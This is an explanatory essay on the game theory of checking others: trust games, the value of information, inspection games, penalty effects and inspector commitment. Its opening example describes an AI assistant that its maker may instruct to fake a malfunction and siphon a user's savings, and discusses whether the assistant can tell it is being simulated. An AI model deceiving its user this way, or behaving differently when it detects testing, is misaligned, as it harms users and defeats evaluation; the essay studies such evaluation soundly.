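# How the option to monitor or test another party changes strategic behaviour

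## What changes when one party can check another

The option to check another party tends to change how both sides behave, even on the many occasions when nobody checks. A tax office can audit a return, for example, and a buyer can have a mechanic inspect a second-hand car before paying for it. Such checks are a long-standing subject of game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' actions as well as their own. Economists have modelled this effect and tested it in laboratories and in the field. Some recent work deals with AI systems, which a cautious user can sometimes try out in a sandbox before relying on them.

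### A deal that falls through

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) describes Alice, who has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If she accepts and the assistant does its job, it earns a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed the assistant to fake a malfunction and siphon off both her savings and the profit. Alice must decide whether to hand over the money without seeing the instructions.

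The players are Alice and Bobble. The assistant is not a player because it only carries out the instructions Bobble chose. Each outcome gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how much the player likes that outcome. Here we can measure payoffs in thousands of dollars if both players are indifferent to risk. In general, payoffs must reflect a player's attitude to risk so that averages over uncertain outcomes are meaningful (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). The table lists Alice's payoff first.

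| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it gets 25 by cooperating and 150 by defecting. Defecting is therefore its best response, the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other player does. If Alice walks out, Bobble gets 0 whatever it planned to do. Alice can follow this reasoning too, so she expects to lose 100 if she trusts it. She leaves and gets 0, though both would have preferred the outcome that pays 25 each.

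A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the concept. A strategy can be a single action or a mixed strategy, in which the player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If Bobble defects with probability q, trusting earns Alice 25(1 − q) − 100q on average, or 25 − 125q, which is positive only when q is below 0.2.

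Alice never trusts Bobble in any equilibrium of this game. If she trusted even one time in a thousand, Bobble would do best by always defecting, because its choice matters only when the money arrives, and defection then pays six times as much. But if Bobble always defects, Alice does better by never trusting. The equilibria are therefore those in which she always walks out and Bobble defects with a probability of 0.2 or more. At 0.2, trusting is no better for Alice than leaving, because she stands to lose four times what she stands to gain.

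A party commits when it binds itself to a course of action before the other party acts, in a way the other party can see and believe. If Bobble could commit to cooperating, Alice would get 25 by trusting and 0 by not trusting, so she would trust, and Bobble would get 25 instead of 0. Committing to trust would not help Alice, because Bobble would take the money.

Turocy and von Stengel analyze a similar game between an internet provider and a customer. High quality costs the provider more, the customer wants the service only if the quality is high, and the two cannot write a verifiable quality level into the contract. When each chooses without seeing the other's choice, the provider picks low quality, the customer doesn't buy, and each gets a payoff of 1. When the provider must commit to a quality level first and the customer sees it before deciding, the provider picks high quality, the customer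 buys, and each gets 2. Both versions have the same four possible outcomes and payoffs, and they differ only in who moves first and what the other side sees.

### Adding an option to the game

The trust game so far is a base game, meaning the interaction when neither party can check the other. An affordance is an extra option added to a base game, such as the power to commit, the chance to talk beforehand, or the chance to meet again. Comparing the equilibria with and without an affordance shows what it contributes.

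The option to check another party can make a good outcome possible without ruling out the bad one. Turocy and von Stengel also consider a contract that lets the customer cancel if the service turns out to be poor. Selling low quality now earns the provider 1 instead of 3, and high quality with a sale becomes an equilibrium. The old equilibrium still exists, however: if the customer is not going to buy, the provider has no reason to offer high quality, and if the quality is low, the customer has no reason to buy. Kovařík and colleagues find the same when they let Alice pay to inspect the assistant.

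Evaluation is any way of learning how a party behaves by observing it. It includes inspection, audit, testing, monitoring and simulation, which means running or analysing a copy of an agent before dealing with it. The party that can check is the evaluator, and the other is the evaluated party. In the trust game, evaluation gives Alice a third action. She can find out what Bobble has told the assistant to do, then trust if the instructions are honest and walk out if they are not. If the check is free and perfect, this action gives each of them 25 if Bobble cooperates and 0 if it defects. Bobble can get its 150 from defecting only if Alice hands over the money without checking.

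Bobble settles the instructions before it knows whether Alice will check, so it responds to how likely a check is. An option that she seldom uses can therefore keep Bobble honest even on days when she doesn't check. If Bobble is certain that she will never check, the option changes nothing. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for checks that cost too much to be worth running, where the equilibria are those of the base game. The number of offences an inspectorate catches is therefore a poor measure of its effect, because the count can be low either when it deters nearly everyone or when it hardly ever looks.

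It also matters what the evaluator does not know. In Alice's case it is a hidden action, something Bobble chooses. In other cases it is a hidden type, a fixed trait of the other party. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* retells the best-known example, George Akerlof's used-car market of 1970. The dealer knows which cars are bad, but the customer does not and may buy nothing for fear of paying a good-car price for a bad car. Dealers got around this problem by certifying their cars and backing the certificates with warranties, which amounts to adding evaluation and commitment to the same base game.

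Game theorists traditionally call uncertainty about another player's payoffs incomplete information, and uncertainty about a player's earlier moves imperfect information. The lecture notes *Bayesian Games* describe how John Harsanyi turned the first into the second by adding a player called nature, which picks the type at random at the start. One method can then handle both, but checking has different effects in the two cases. Checking a hidden type can separate good types from bad, which economists call screening. Checking a hidden action can also discipline the player, because a player who expects a check may act differently. Nature has no payoffs, so the prospect of a check cannot change the type it picks.

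A check also has to be expected to discipline the evaluated party. A plainclothes store detective whom no shoplifter suspects will catch thieves but not deter them, while a camera over the door mostly deters them. A common arrangement between full secrecy and full announcement is that everybody knows checks happen but nobody knows when. Kovařík and colleagues assume a version of this in which Bobble knows that Alice can simulate the assistant, but the assistant either cannot tell whether it is in a simulation or cannot act on that knowledge.

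### What a check is worth if the other side does not react

The simplest case to calculate is the one in which the evaluated party's conduct is fixed. Bobble may never have heard of source-code reviews, or Alice may be drawing one company at random from a population in which a share q are crooks. Either way, q is a given number, and Alice has what Turocy and von Stengel call a decision problem, a game with only one player.

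The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Kovařík and colleagues define it for their games as Alice's average payoff when she learns Bobble's action and picks her best reply each time, minus her average payoff when she has to pick a single strategy against Bobble's whole mixture of actions.

With a perfect check, she earns 25 when Bobble cooperates and 0 when it would have defected, for an average of 25(1 − q). Without a check, she earns an average of 25 − 125q if q is at most 0.2. If q is higher, she walks out and earns 0. The check is therefore worth 100q up to q = 0.2 and 25(1 − q) above that, with a maximum of 20 at q = 0.2.

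| Chance of defection, q | Average payoff without a check | Average payoff with a perfect check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 18.75 | 23.75 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The check helps Alice in a different way on each side of the peak. When q is below 0.2, she would trust Bobble without the check, so it saves her from losing 100 in the fraction q of cases in which he means to rob her. When q is above 0.2, she would walk away without the check, so it lets her gain 25 whenever he is honest. At either end of the table, the check is worthless because she is already sure what Bobble intends, and no result could change what she does.

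Real checks make mistakes. A check might never accuse an honest Bobble but miss half of the dishonest instructions. If q is 0.1, Alice avoids half of the losses she would otherwise suffer, and the check is worth 5, compared with 10 for a perfect one. If q is 0.3, a clean result lowers the chance of defection to about 0.18, just low enough to make trusting worthwhile, and the check is worth only 2.5, compared with 17.5 for a perfect one. Once q passes one third, even a clean result leaves too much risk, so Alice walks out whatever the check reports, and it is worth nothing to her. In none of these cases does the value fall below zero, as long as Alice knows how often the check errs.

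### Why free information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker

That floor at zero is an instance of Good's theorem, named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson. Alice can achieve anything with the check that she could achieve without it because, in the words of Leonard Savage, whom Wheeler quotes, "the person is free to ignore the observation".

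In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the proof with an analogy. A government that wants to maximise total income can choose one tax regime for the whole country, or it can give each state the regime that suits that state best. The second policy does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in total. The states correspond to possible test results. An informed chooser can pick the best act for each result, while an uninformed one has to use a single act for all of them, and a sum of separate maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum. The informed chooser therefore does at least as well on average, though a particular result can still mislead the person who acts on it.

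It also requires that looking cost no money, take no time and forgo no other opportunities. Looking must also not affect any event on which the success of the available acts depends, though it may affect what the decision-maker believes about those events.

Philosophers dispute whether even these conditions suffice. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone who glances at an unmarked dial with 60 positions and can locate the hand only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of the three are even, so the evidence favours even although the position is odd. The glance misleads in the same way at every position. Someone offered bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar if it wins, should decline both before looking but will buy the losing one afterwards. Ahmed and Salow grant that this description of the evidence is open to dispute. Wheeler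 finds a separate exception for people whose uncertainty is a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Neither exception applies to Alice's calculation, because the perfect check returns a plain "cooperate" or "defect" and q is a single known number.

### When the other side sees the check coming

The condition that does apply to her is that looking must not change the relevant events. Her success depends on which instructions Bobble chooses, and Bobble may choose differently because it expects her to look. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* distinguishes competitive decisions from ordinary ones on the same basis, that competitors are part of the decision-maker's environment and may change in response to an experiment.

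The change can work in Alice's favour, and then the formula undervalues the check. Suppose Bobble would certainly defect if Alice could not check, so that q = 1 and the value of a perfect check in the table is 0. If expecting the check leads Bobble to send an honest assistant instead, Alice gets 25 rather than 0. The whole gain comes from Bobble's change of plan, since Alice learns nothing from the check that she could not have predicted.

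Information can also hurt the party that has it. Wheeler takes an example from a textbook by Martin Osborne. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Player 2 has a moderate option that does tolerably in both, and two specialised options, each of which is best in one state and yields nothing in the other. Player 1 can play safe for a payoff of 1, or take a risk that yields 2 if player 2 picks the moderate option and 0 otherwise. When neither knows the state, player 2 picks the moderate option, player 1 takes the risk, and each gets 2. If player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows that she has, she will use a specialised option. Player 1 foresees this and plays safe, so player 2 gets at most 1.5. Savage's solution of ignoring the information no longer helps her, because player 1 has no reason to believe that she will ignore it.

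Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, disputes the conclusion that information itself does the damage, since the argument compares the equilibria of two different games. In Osborne's example, player 1 also learns that player 2 is informed. Neyman embeds both situations in one larger game and proves that if only one player's information becomes finer, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. This gives some theoretical support to the distinction between secret and announced checks. If Alice can look without Bobble suspecting that she might, q does not change and the guarantee for lone decision-makers applies to her again. However, a check that Bobble does not suspect cannot make it behave any better.

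Once Bobble anticipates Alice, she can no longer read the value of a check off the table, because that value depends on q, and q depends on how likely she is to check. If Bobble is sure she will always check, its best response is to cooperate. But then q = 0, so the check is worth nothing to her, and she would rather skip it if checking lowers her payoff even slightly. If Bobble expects her to trust it without checking, it defects.

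## The inspection game: why some cheating and some checking persist

The same circle arises wherever an authority enforces a rule. Game theorists study it in the inspection game, where an inspector decides whether to check and an inspectee decides whether to break the rule, each without seeing the other's choice. Alice could always stop dealing with Bobble, but an inspector such as a tax office cannot stop dealing with a taxpayer it distrusts.

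A factory can either treat its waste or dump it in a river. Dumping gains it g = 10 if it isn't caught. If the inspector visits and catches it, the factory pays a fine and ends up F = 40 worse off than if it had complied. A visit costs the inspector c = 5. An undetected violation costs the inspector L = 50, because the agency has to clean up the river. Visits come early enough to prevent the damage, so a detected violation costs the inspector only c. The table lists the inspector's payoff first.

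| | Factory complies | Factory dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector visits** | −5, 0 | −5, −40 |
| **Inspector stays away** | 0, 0 | −50, 10 |

No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium in this game. If the inspector stays away and the factory complies, the factory can gain 10 by dumping. If the factory dumps, the inspector can cut a loss of 50 to 5 by visiting. If the inspector visits, the factory does better to comply, and once it complies, the inspector can save 5 by staying away. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium if players may randomise, so this game's equilibrium must be in mixed strategies.

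Suppose the inspector visits with probability p. Dumping then earns the factory 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, on average, and complying earns it 0. The two are equal at p = 0.2, or in general at g/(g + F). If visits were more likely than this, the factory would always comply and the inspector would have no reason to visit. If they were less likely, the factory would always dump and the inspector would want to visit every day. Suppose also that the factory dumps with probability q. Staying away costs the inspector 50q on average, while a visit costs 5 whether or not the factory is dumping. These are equal at q = 0.1, or in general at c/L. At any other violation rate, the inspector would either always visit or never visit, and the factory would then change its behaviour.

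Over a hundred days, the inspector makes about 20 visits and finds a violation on 2 of them. The factory dumps on 10 days and gets away with it on 8. It gains 80 from those 8 days and loses 80 on the other 2, so dumping brings it no net gain. The factory would dump every day if the visiting rate fell to 15%, which could happen if an accountant recommended cutting the budget because 18 of the 20 visits found no violation.

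### Whose payoffs set which rate

The factory's payoffs determine how often the inspector visits, and the inspector's payoffs determine how often the factory dumps. Changing one number at a time shows this.

| | Visits | Violations | Inspector's average daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 20% | 10% | 5 |
| Penalty F doubled to 80 | 11% | 10% | 5 |
| Gain g doubled to 20 | 33% | 10% | 5 |
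| Cost of a visit c halved to 2.5 | 20% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Damage L doubled to 100 | 20% | 5% | 5 |

Doubling the penalty nearly halves the number of visits but doesn't change the number of violations. The inspector saves nothing overall, because spending on visits falls by 0.44 a day while damage from undetected violations rises by the same amount. Halving the cost of a visit leaves the visiting rate unchanged but halves violations, because the inspector now finds it worth visiting even when a violation is less likely.

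Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, bases an argument about public policy on the penalty result. He compares a person without an umbrella deciding whether to go out with a driver in a hurry deciding whether to speed. The chance of rain does not depend on how many people go out, but the chance of meeting a patrol depends on how many people speed. Someone who treats the police like the weather commits what he calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, named after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

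Tsebelis was arguing mainly against the economic approach to crime that Gary Becker founded in 1968. In its simplest form, a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the penalty multiplied by a fixed chance of capture, so a higher penalty always deters. Tsebelis replied that the chance of capture changes as the police respond to offenders. When penalties rise, drivers slow down at first. The police then catch few people, so they send out fewer patrols, and the drivers speed up again. He derived the same result for measures that reward people for keeping the law, such as welfare programmes that make an honest life more attractive. He extended the argument to regulated firms, to economic sanctions between countries and to hierarchies, where a head office that raises its penalties can monitor less but will see no less misconduct. Anyone who wants fewer violations has to change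 the monitors' payoffs.

Tsebelis cited as evidence a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which Daniel Nagin found the available studies too weak to confirm that penalties deter. This is weak support, because failing to confirm an effect does not show that there is none. Tsebelis himself noted that legislators may also toughen sentences because crime has risen, which can hide a deterrent effect in the statistics. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) lists several later field studies that find an effect of punishment and several that do not, so whether Tsebelis's argument holds depends mostly on its premises.

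### When penalties matter after all

One premise is that a factory caught dumping ends up worse off than if it had complied. Suppose the fine were so low that the factory still came out 2 ahead after paying it. The factory would dump every day and the inspector would visit every day. Raising the fine until getting caught was worse than complying would cut violations from 100% to 10%. Increases beyond that point would not reduce violations further. Tsebelis allows for this in his discussion of sanctions, where a target country carries on if it gains more from its conduct than it loses from the sanctions. Similarly, if a visit costs more than the damage it prevents, the inspector never visits and the factory always dumps, whatever the fine.

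Franckx (2002), in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*, sets out two further objections, which the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen raised in 1992. The first is that police forces announce a policy and stick to it, rather than choosing at the same moment as offenders, and penalties then affect crime again. Tsebelis had claimed that his rates still hold when the police move first, because a force that patrolled more heavily would see violations vanish and want to cut back, but this assumes that the force is free to do so.

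Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's second objection is that the model allows only all-or-nothing choices. They compare the offender to a shopper who must buy either fifty apples or none. A lower price may not change what this shopper buys, but someone who could buy single apples might take two or three. They find equilibria without randomising, in which the penalty does affect crime, when offenders can vary the seriousness of their crimes and the police can vary their effort by small degrees. Tsebelis answered in 1993 with a model in which even large changes in penalties did not change the offenders' mixed strategy, and he attributed the difference to the shape of the payoff functions his critics had used.

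Franckx studies an intermediate case in which a firm chooses among several levels of spending on compliance, the inspector cannot commit to a visiting rate, and the fines do not go to the inspector. He finds that the schedule of fines determines which two levels the firm mixes between, while the inspector's costs and benefits determine how often the firm picks each one. A small change in a fine therefore does not affect the firm's behaviour, but a large one can move the firm to a different pair of levels.

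The factory can illustrate this if we give it a third option, a minor leak that gains it 2 if nobody notices, costs it 20 if the inspector comes, and does damage of only 2, too little to justify a visit. As long as the penalty for dumping is below 100, leaking is never worthwhile, and the factory mixes between complying and dumping as before. Above 100, visits become so rare that leaking is better for the factory than complying. A penalty of 160 reduces dumping from 10% of days to about 6%, but the factory leaks on all other days and so never fully complies. Tsebelis's own theorem for games with more than two actions allows for this, because it includes the possibility that a change in payoffs alters which actions a player mixes.

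The remaining premise is that the size of the penalty does not affect the inspector's payoff. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, conclude that Tsebelis's result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how the players are linked. Money links them in the tax game that Chiarini and Marzano (2016) analyse in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*. An evader who fails an audit pays the tax T plus a fine of d times T, and the revenue agency keeps both. The equilibrium evasion rate is c/(T(1 + d)), where c is the cost of an audit. This rate falls as the fine rises, because a larger fine makes an audit worth running even when fewer people evade. If the tax is 100 and an audit costs 20, a fine equal to the tax gives 10% evasion and 50% audits, while a fine of three times the tax gives 5% evasion and 25% audits.

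Chiarini and Marzano also argue that the two sides' payoffs can never be independent in a crime game, which seems too strong. Police officers do not keep speeding fines, and Franckx assumes that an environmental agency's staff care about how many offenders they catch, not how much money they collect. Punishing an offender can also reduce the inspector's payoff. If each conviction cost the factory's inspector an extra 10 in court fees, catching a violation would be worth less and the violation rate would rise from 10% to 12.5%. A penalty that is expensive to impose, such as a long prison term, could therefore increase crime if the inspector had to bear the expense.

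### What it means to cheat one day in ten

Mixed strategies are an odd description of how people behave. In equilibrium the factory earns the same on average whether it dumps or complies, so it has no particular reason to dump on exactly 10% of days. Chiarini and Marzano ask why either side would want to randomise when doing so seems only to keep the other side indifferent. They conclude that it is misleading to read the crime game as one in which both sides randomise.

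The usual answer comes from a 1973 result by Harsanyi, known as purification. Suppose the factory's gain from dumping varies a little from day to day, spread evenly between 9 and 11, and only the factory knows the day's figure. If the inspector visits on about 21% of days, the factory does better by dumping when its gain is above 10.8 and by complying when it is below. The factory then has a definite best action each day, but it dumps on one day in ten, and its choice looks random to the inspector. As the variation shrinks, the visiting rate goes back to 20%.

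Chiarini and Marzano use this result to explain how their tax game would work in practice, but it does not restore the penalty's effect on cheating. If the penalty in the factory example doubles to 80, visits drop to about 12% and the factory still dumps on one day in ten. Tsebelis had cited Harsanyi in support of his own theorem. Penalties work in the tax game because the agency keeps the fines.

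The rates can also represent shares of a population in which people copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating what to do. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate this with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At each step, one citizen and one inspector compare their latest payoffs with those of another pair. Each may switch strategy if their counterpart did better, and a larger difference makes switching more likely. An inspection costs 1 and catching a criminal earns 4, so the equilibrium crime rate is 25%.

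In infinitely large populations, crime and inspection rise and fall in endless cycles. Crime averages exactly 25% over a cycle whatever the penalty, as Tsebelis would expect. The penalty does affect the size of the swings, however, and when it is very high, crime swings between nearly zero and nearly 100%. In a finite population, chance eventually wipes out one of the behaviours, which cannot return because there is nobody left to copy. Ishikawa and Fontanari ran 100,000 simulations for each combination of payoffs, all starting with half the citizens as criminals and half the inspectors inspecting. Crime almost always died out when the penalty was very high, because the swings took it so close to zero. It also died out when the penalty was barely larger than the gain from crime. In that case nearly all the inspectors were inspecting for long stretches, so non-inspection died out, and then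 crime did too. Crime was most likely to take over when the penalty was between these extremes.

In the model, the penalty stops mattering in the limit where inspectors are very few compared with citizens. If crime starts below 25%, inspectors stop inspecting before it has time to grow, and it eventually spreads to the whole population. If it starts above 25%, all the inspectors inspect and crime dies out.

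These results depend heavily on the assumption that people never try something that nobody else is doing. In this model, a town where everyone obeys the law and no one patrols stays that way forever, although any resident could profit by stealing. If one resident tried stealing, the cycle would start again. Penalties affect which behaviour disappears first in the model, but while both behaviours survive, the average crime rate is still the one given by Tsebelis's formula.

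### Inspection games in the laboratory

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports a direct test of the penalty result with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. The subjects first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from each other, and half became inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors, with one inspector assigned to each inspectee. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points to inspect and earned 10 if the inspection uncovered a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in the low-punishment rounds and 25 in the high-punishment rounds, a net loss of 1 or 20 after the gain from the theft. Every subject played 15 rounds at each punishment level, some starting with the low level and others with the high.

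With these payoffs, the equilibrium inspection rate falls from 83% under low punishment to 20% under high punishment, while the theft rate stays at 50%. In the experiment, both rates fell. According to early estimates from a talk on the data (Rauhut 2006, *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*), inspections fell by 15 percentage points, rather than the predicted 63, and theft fell by 21 points, although no change was predicted.

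Higher punishment deterred theft largely because inspectors did not reduce their checks as much as they should have. Rauhut and Junker, who analyse the same data, point out that inspectors checked too much when punishment was high and too little when it was low. When punishment was high, more than 20% of thieves faced an inspection and a heavy loss, so stealing lost money on average and it made sense to steal less. Rauhut and Junker then simulated players who misjudge how often the other side acts, and players who also make random errors in choosing. They conclude that real subjects do both, and that punishment works because people are not the perfect strategists that the equilibrium assumes.

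Tsebelis could reply that 15 rounds are too few. His argument is about where behaviour settles once the police have adjusted, and he accepts that crime will fall in the short run. Rauhut compared the subjects' choices with a learning model called fictitious play, in which each player chooses the best reply to what opponents have done so far, and found that the subjects learned only slowly. So we can't tell from the experiment whether theft would have climbed back to 50% after several hundred rounds. But laws, budgets and police chiefs also change, so a legislator may only need an effect that lasts until the next change.

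Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the other half of the theory by varying the inspectors' incentives in a similar game of theft and inspection with 200 subjects. In equilibrium, stronger incentives for inspectors should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspections increased. Rauhut distinguishes a strategic effect, in which one side's incentives change the other side's behaviour, from an own effect, in which they change that side's own behaviour. Only the strategic effect exists in equilibrium, but both experiments found the two together. Theft therefore fell under both the policy Tsebelis recommended and the one he thought futile.

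Fines and bonuses that pass between the two players restore the link that Chiarini and Marzano had in mind. If the inspector collects a fine from each violator, violations should fall. If the inspector must pay a bonus to everyone who passes an inspection, inspecting an honest person becomes more expensive, and violations should rise. In the factory game, a bonus of 5 would raise the violation rate from 10% to 18%. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) tested both instruments in the laboratory in *Encouraging Compliance*. Fines reduced violations, as predicted, but bonuses did not.

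Rewards worked much better when employers could decide whether to give them. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2015) paired 178 subjects in Nottingham as employers and employees and kept each pair together for at least 70 rounds. In each round, the employee chose whether to work or shirk and the employer chose whether to inspect. An employee who worked earned 20 points either way, while one who shirked earned 35 without an inspection and 15 with one. The employer earned 45 without an inspection and 30 with one if the employee worked, and 5 without an inspection and 10 with one if the employee shirked. If each round were a separate game, the equilibrium inspection and shirking rates would both be 75%.

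In some treatments, the employer could also spend up to 5 points to sanction or reward the employee after seeing what the employee had done. Each point spent took 3 points from the employee or gave the employee 3. Some employers could do this only after an inspection, and others at any time. Another 72 subjects played versions with both sanctions and rewards.

| What the employer could use | Inspections | Shirking | Combined earnings per round |
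|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium of a single round | 75% | 75% | 35.0 |
| Neither instrument | 70% | 46% | 42.9 |
| Sanctions, only after inspecting | 56% | 29% | 47.5 |
| Sanctions, at any time | 55% | 29% | 46.8 |
| Rewards, only after inspecting | 76% | 29% | 48.7 |
| Rewards, at any time | 32% | 15% | 62.5 |
| Both, only after inspecting | 66% | 31% | 47.2 |
| Both, at any time | 20% | 11% | 64.7 |

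Even without either instrument, employees worked far more often than the equilibrium rate. With inspections at 70%, they earned an average of 21 points by shirking and 20 by working, yet they shirked less than half the time. Employers inspected too much. At the average shirking rate, an employer would have earned about 27 points a round without inspecting and 21 by inspecting. Some of this may have been deliberate, because employers faced the same employee for dozens of rounds and so had reason to spend money on a reputation for vigilance.

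A selfish employer would never use sanctions or rewards in a game with only one round, since both cost money and come after the employee has acted. In the experiment, employers used both. Sanctions worked mainly as a threat. When sanctions required an inspection, shirkers who received the maximum sanction shirked again in the next round 48% of the time, compared with 50% of those who received no sanction. Rewards worked when employers paid them. When employers could give rewards freely, employees who worked without being inspected and received the full reward shirked in the next round only 2% of the time, compared with 32% after receiving nothing. Some of that gap could reflect pairs that got on well from the start, but Nosenzo and colleagues also compared rounds within each pair and found that larger rewards were still associated with less shirking.

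Sanctions and rewards also differed in who gained. With sanctions, employers kept all of the increase in earnings, and employees were slightly worse off than with neither instrument, though their loss was not statistically significant. With freely given rewards, employers earned 33 points a round instead of 23 and employees 29 instead of 20, while inspections fell by more than half.

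## Committing to check

In equilibrium, the factory's inspector loses 5 a day, with 1 spent on visits and 4 on cleaning the river after dumping that nobody caught. Suppose the inspector could make a binding announcement that it will visit on 21% of days, picked at random. Dumping would then earn the factory an average of 10 − 50 × 0.21 = −0.5 a day, while complying would still earn it 0. The factory would comply every day, and the inspector would lose only the 1.05 a day that its visits cost. As the announced rate falls towards 20%, this loss falls towards 1.

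Game theorists call this arrangement inspector leadership, because the inspector moves first and the inspectee responds. The inspector visits about as often as before, but the factory stops dumping. The factory loses nothing, since dumping brought it no net gain.

### Who can announce what

The idea goes back to game theorists' work on arms control in the 1960s. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) assumed that the inspector can announce its random strategy in advance, but that the other player cannot threaten to break its earlier promise to behave.

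It matters a lot that only the inspector can commit. If the factory could bind itself to dump on 9% of days, a visit would cost the inspector 5 and save it only 4.5 on average, so the inspector would stay away. The factory would then gain 0.9 a day and the inspector would lose 4.5. But a factory that published such a plan would be confessing to an offence, whereas an inspector can publish its visiting rate. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives this as the reason the inspector is the one who can lead, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the standard survey of the field, treats leadership as a natural fit for inspection problems.

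The inspector needs to commit to a random rate. A promise to visit every day would also stop the dumping, but it would cost 5 a day, the same as making no commitment. A promise never to visit would cost 50. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that in finite two-player games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the game without a leader.

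Commitment also changes the effect of a penalty. Without commitment, doubling the penalty did not reduce the inspector's loss. An inspector that commits first can respond by announcing an inspection rate just above 11%, which cuts its loss from about 1 to about 0.56 while the factory still complies. The higher penalty still doesn't reduce violations, which are already at zero, but it lets the inspector secure compliance with fewer inspections.

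The danger is announcing too low a rate. If the factory's gain from dumping were really 12, deterring it would take a rate of 23%. An inspector committed to 21% would then face dumping every day and lose about 40 a day, eight times its loss without commitment. Announcing 25% costs only 0.2 a day more than announcing 21% and deters a factory whose gain is up to 13. An inspector that is unsure of the factory's profits should therefore announce a somewhat higher rate than its best estimate requires.

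Von Stengel studies an inspector with a fixed number of visits, which the inspectee can count. Suppose there are two days and one visit, and the inspectee wants to violate at most once. If a violation goes undetected, the inspectee gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If it is detected, the inspectee loses 4 and the inspector loses 0.1. The inspector loses nothing by visiting. With or without commitment, it visits on the first day with probability one sixth. Without commitment, the inspectee violates on the first day about 53% of the time, and the inspector loses 0.53 on average. With commitment, the inspectee behaves on the first day and violates on the second only if the inspector has already used its visit, so the inspector's average loss falls to 0.17. With commitment over longer periods, the inspectee likewise behaves while any visits remain, then violates freely.

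### The temptation to skip a visit

Once the announcement works, every visit finds a compliant factory, and the inspector would save 5 by skipping the visit. The accountant's complaint that 18 visits out of 20 found nothing now applies to all of them. If the inspector is free to skip visits in response, the factory will expect that, and both return to the original equilibrium. Anyone who promises to test an AI system thoroughly before relying on it faces the same temptation to skip the tests.

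Several economists have studied contracts in which the checking party cannot commit to checking. In Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997), a principal, the party that writes the contract, buys from an agent who alone knows its production costs. A principal that can commit to audits trades off efficient production against the information rent, the extra pay that the agent earns by knowing something the principal doesn't. A principal that cannot commit must also write a contract that gives it a reason to audit, which it has only if the agent sometimes cheats. The agent then earns no information rent, but a high-cost agent has to produce more than it would if the principal knew its costs. Audits are also more frequent than under commitment. In the factory game, the rate of checking hardly differs with or without commitment because the payoffs are fixed in advance, whereas Khalil's principal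 adjusts them through the contract.

The same problem arises in insurance when policyholders can exaggerate a loss and the insurer cannot commit to auditing claims. According to *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, policyholders sometimes lie under the best available contract, which pays too much for large losses and, on average, too little for small ones.

When a principal can commit to auditing, the best contract sets every penalty at either zero or the maximum, and audit errors leave the principal worse off. Pollrich (2015), in *The Maximum Punishment Principle and Precision of Audits under Limited Commitment*, shows that neither rule holds without commitment, because intermediate penalties and imperfect audits can both help give the principal a reason to audit. The principal will pay for an audit only if it expects the result to be worth the price, and an audit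 finds nothing if the contract deters all cheating.

### Ways to bind the inspector

Paying in advance is the simplest remedy. If the agency hires a contractor in January to make the year's visits and cannot get a refund, it saves no money by cancelling a visit in June. The contractor may still be tempted to do the work badly, so the agency needs a way to confirm that the visits took place.

A published rule works if outsiders can tell whether the inspector is following it. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel", or some other device with verifiable odds, to decide each day whether to inspect. Publishing the number of visits at the end of the year is easier, and it exposes an inspector who has stopped going. But if the annual quota is fixed, the factory can count visits, as in the two-day example, and dump safely once the quota is used up. A separate random draw each day avoids this,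 but the total then varies from year to year and so shows less about whether the inspector followed the rule.

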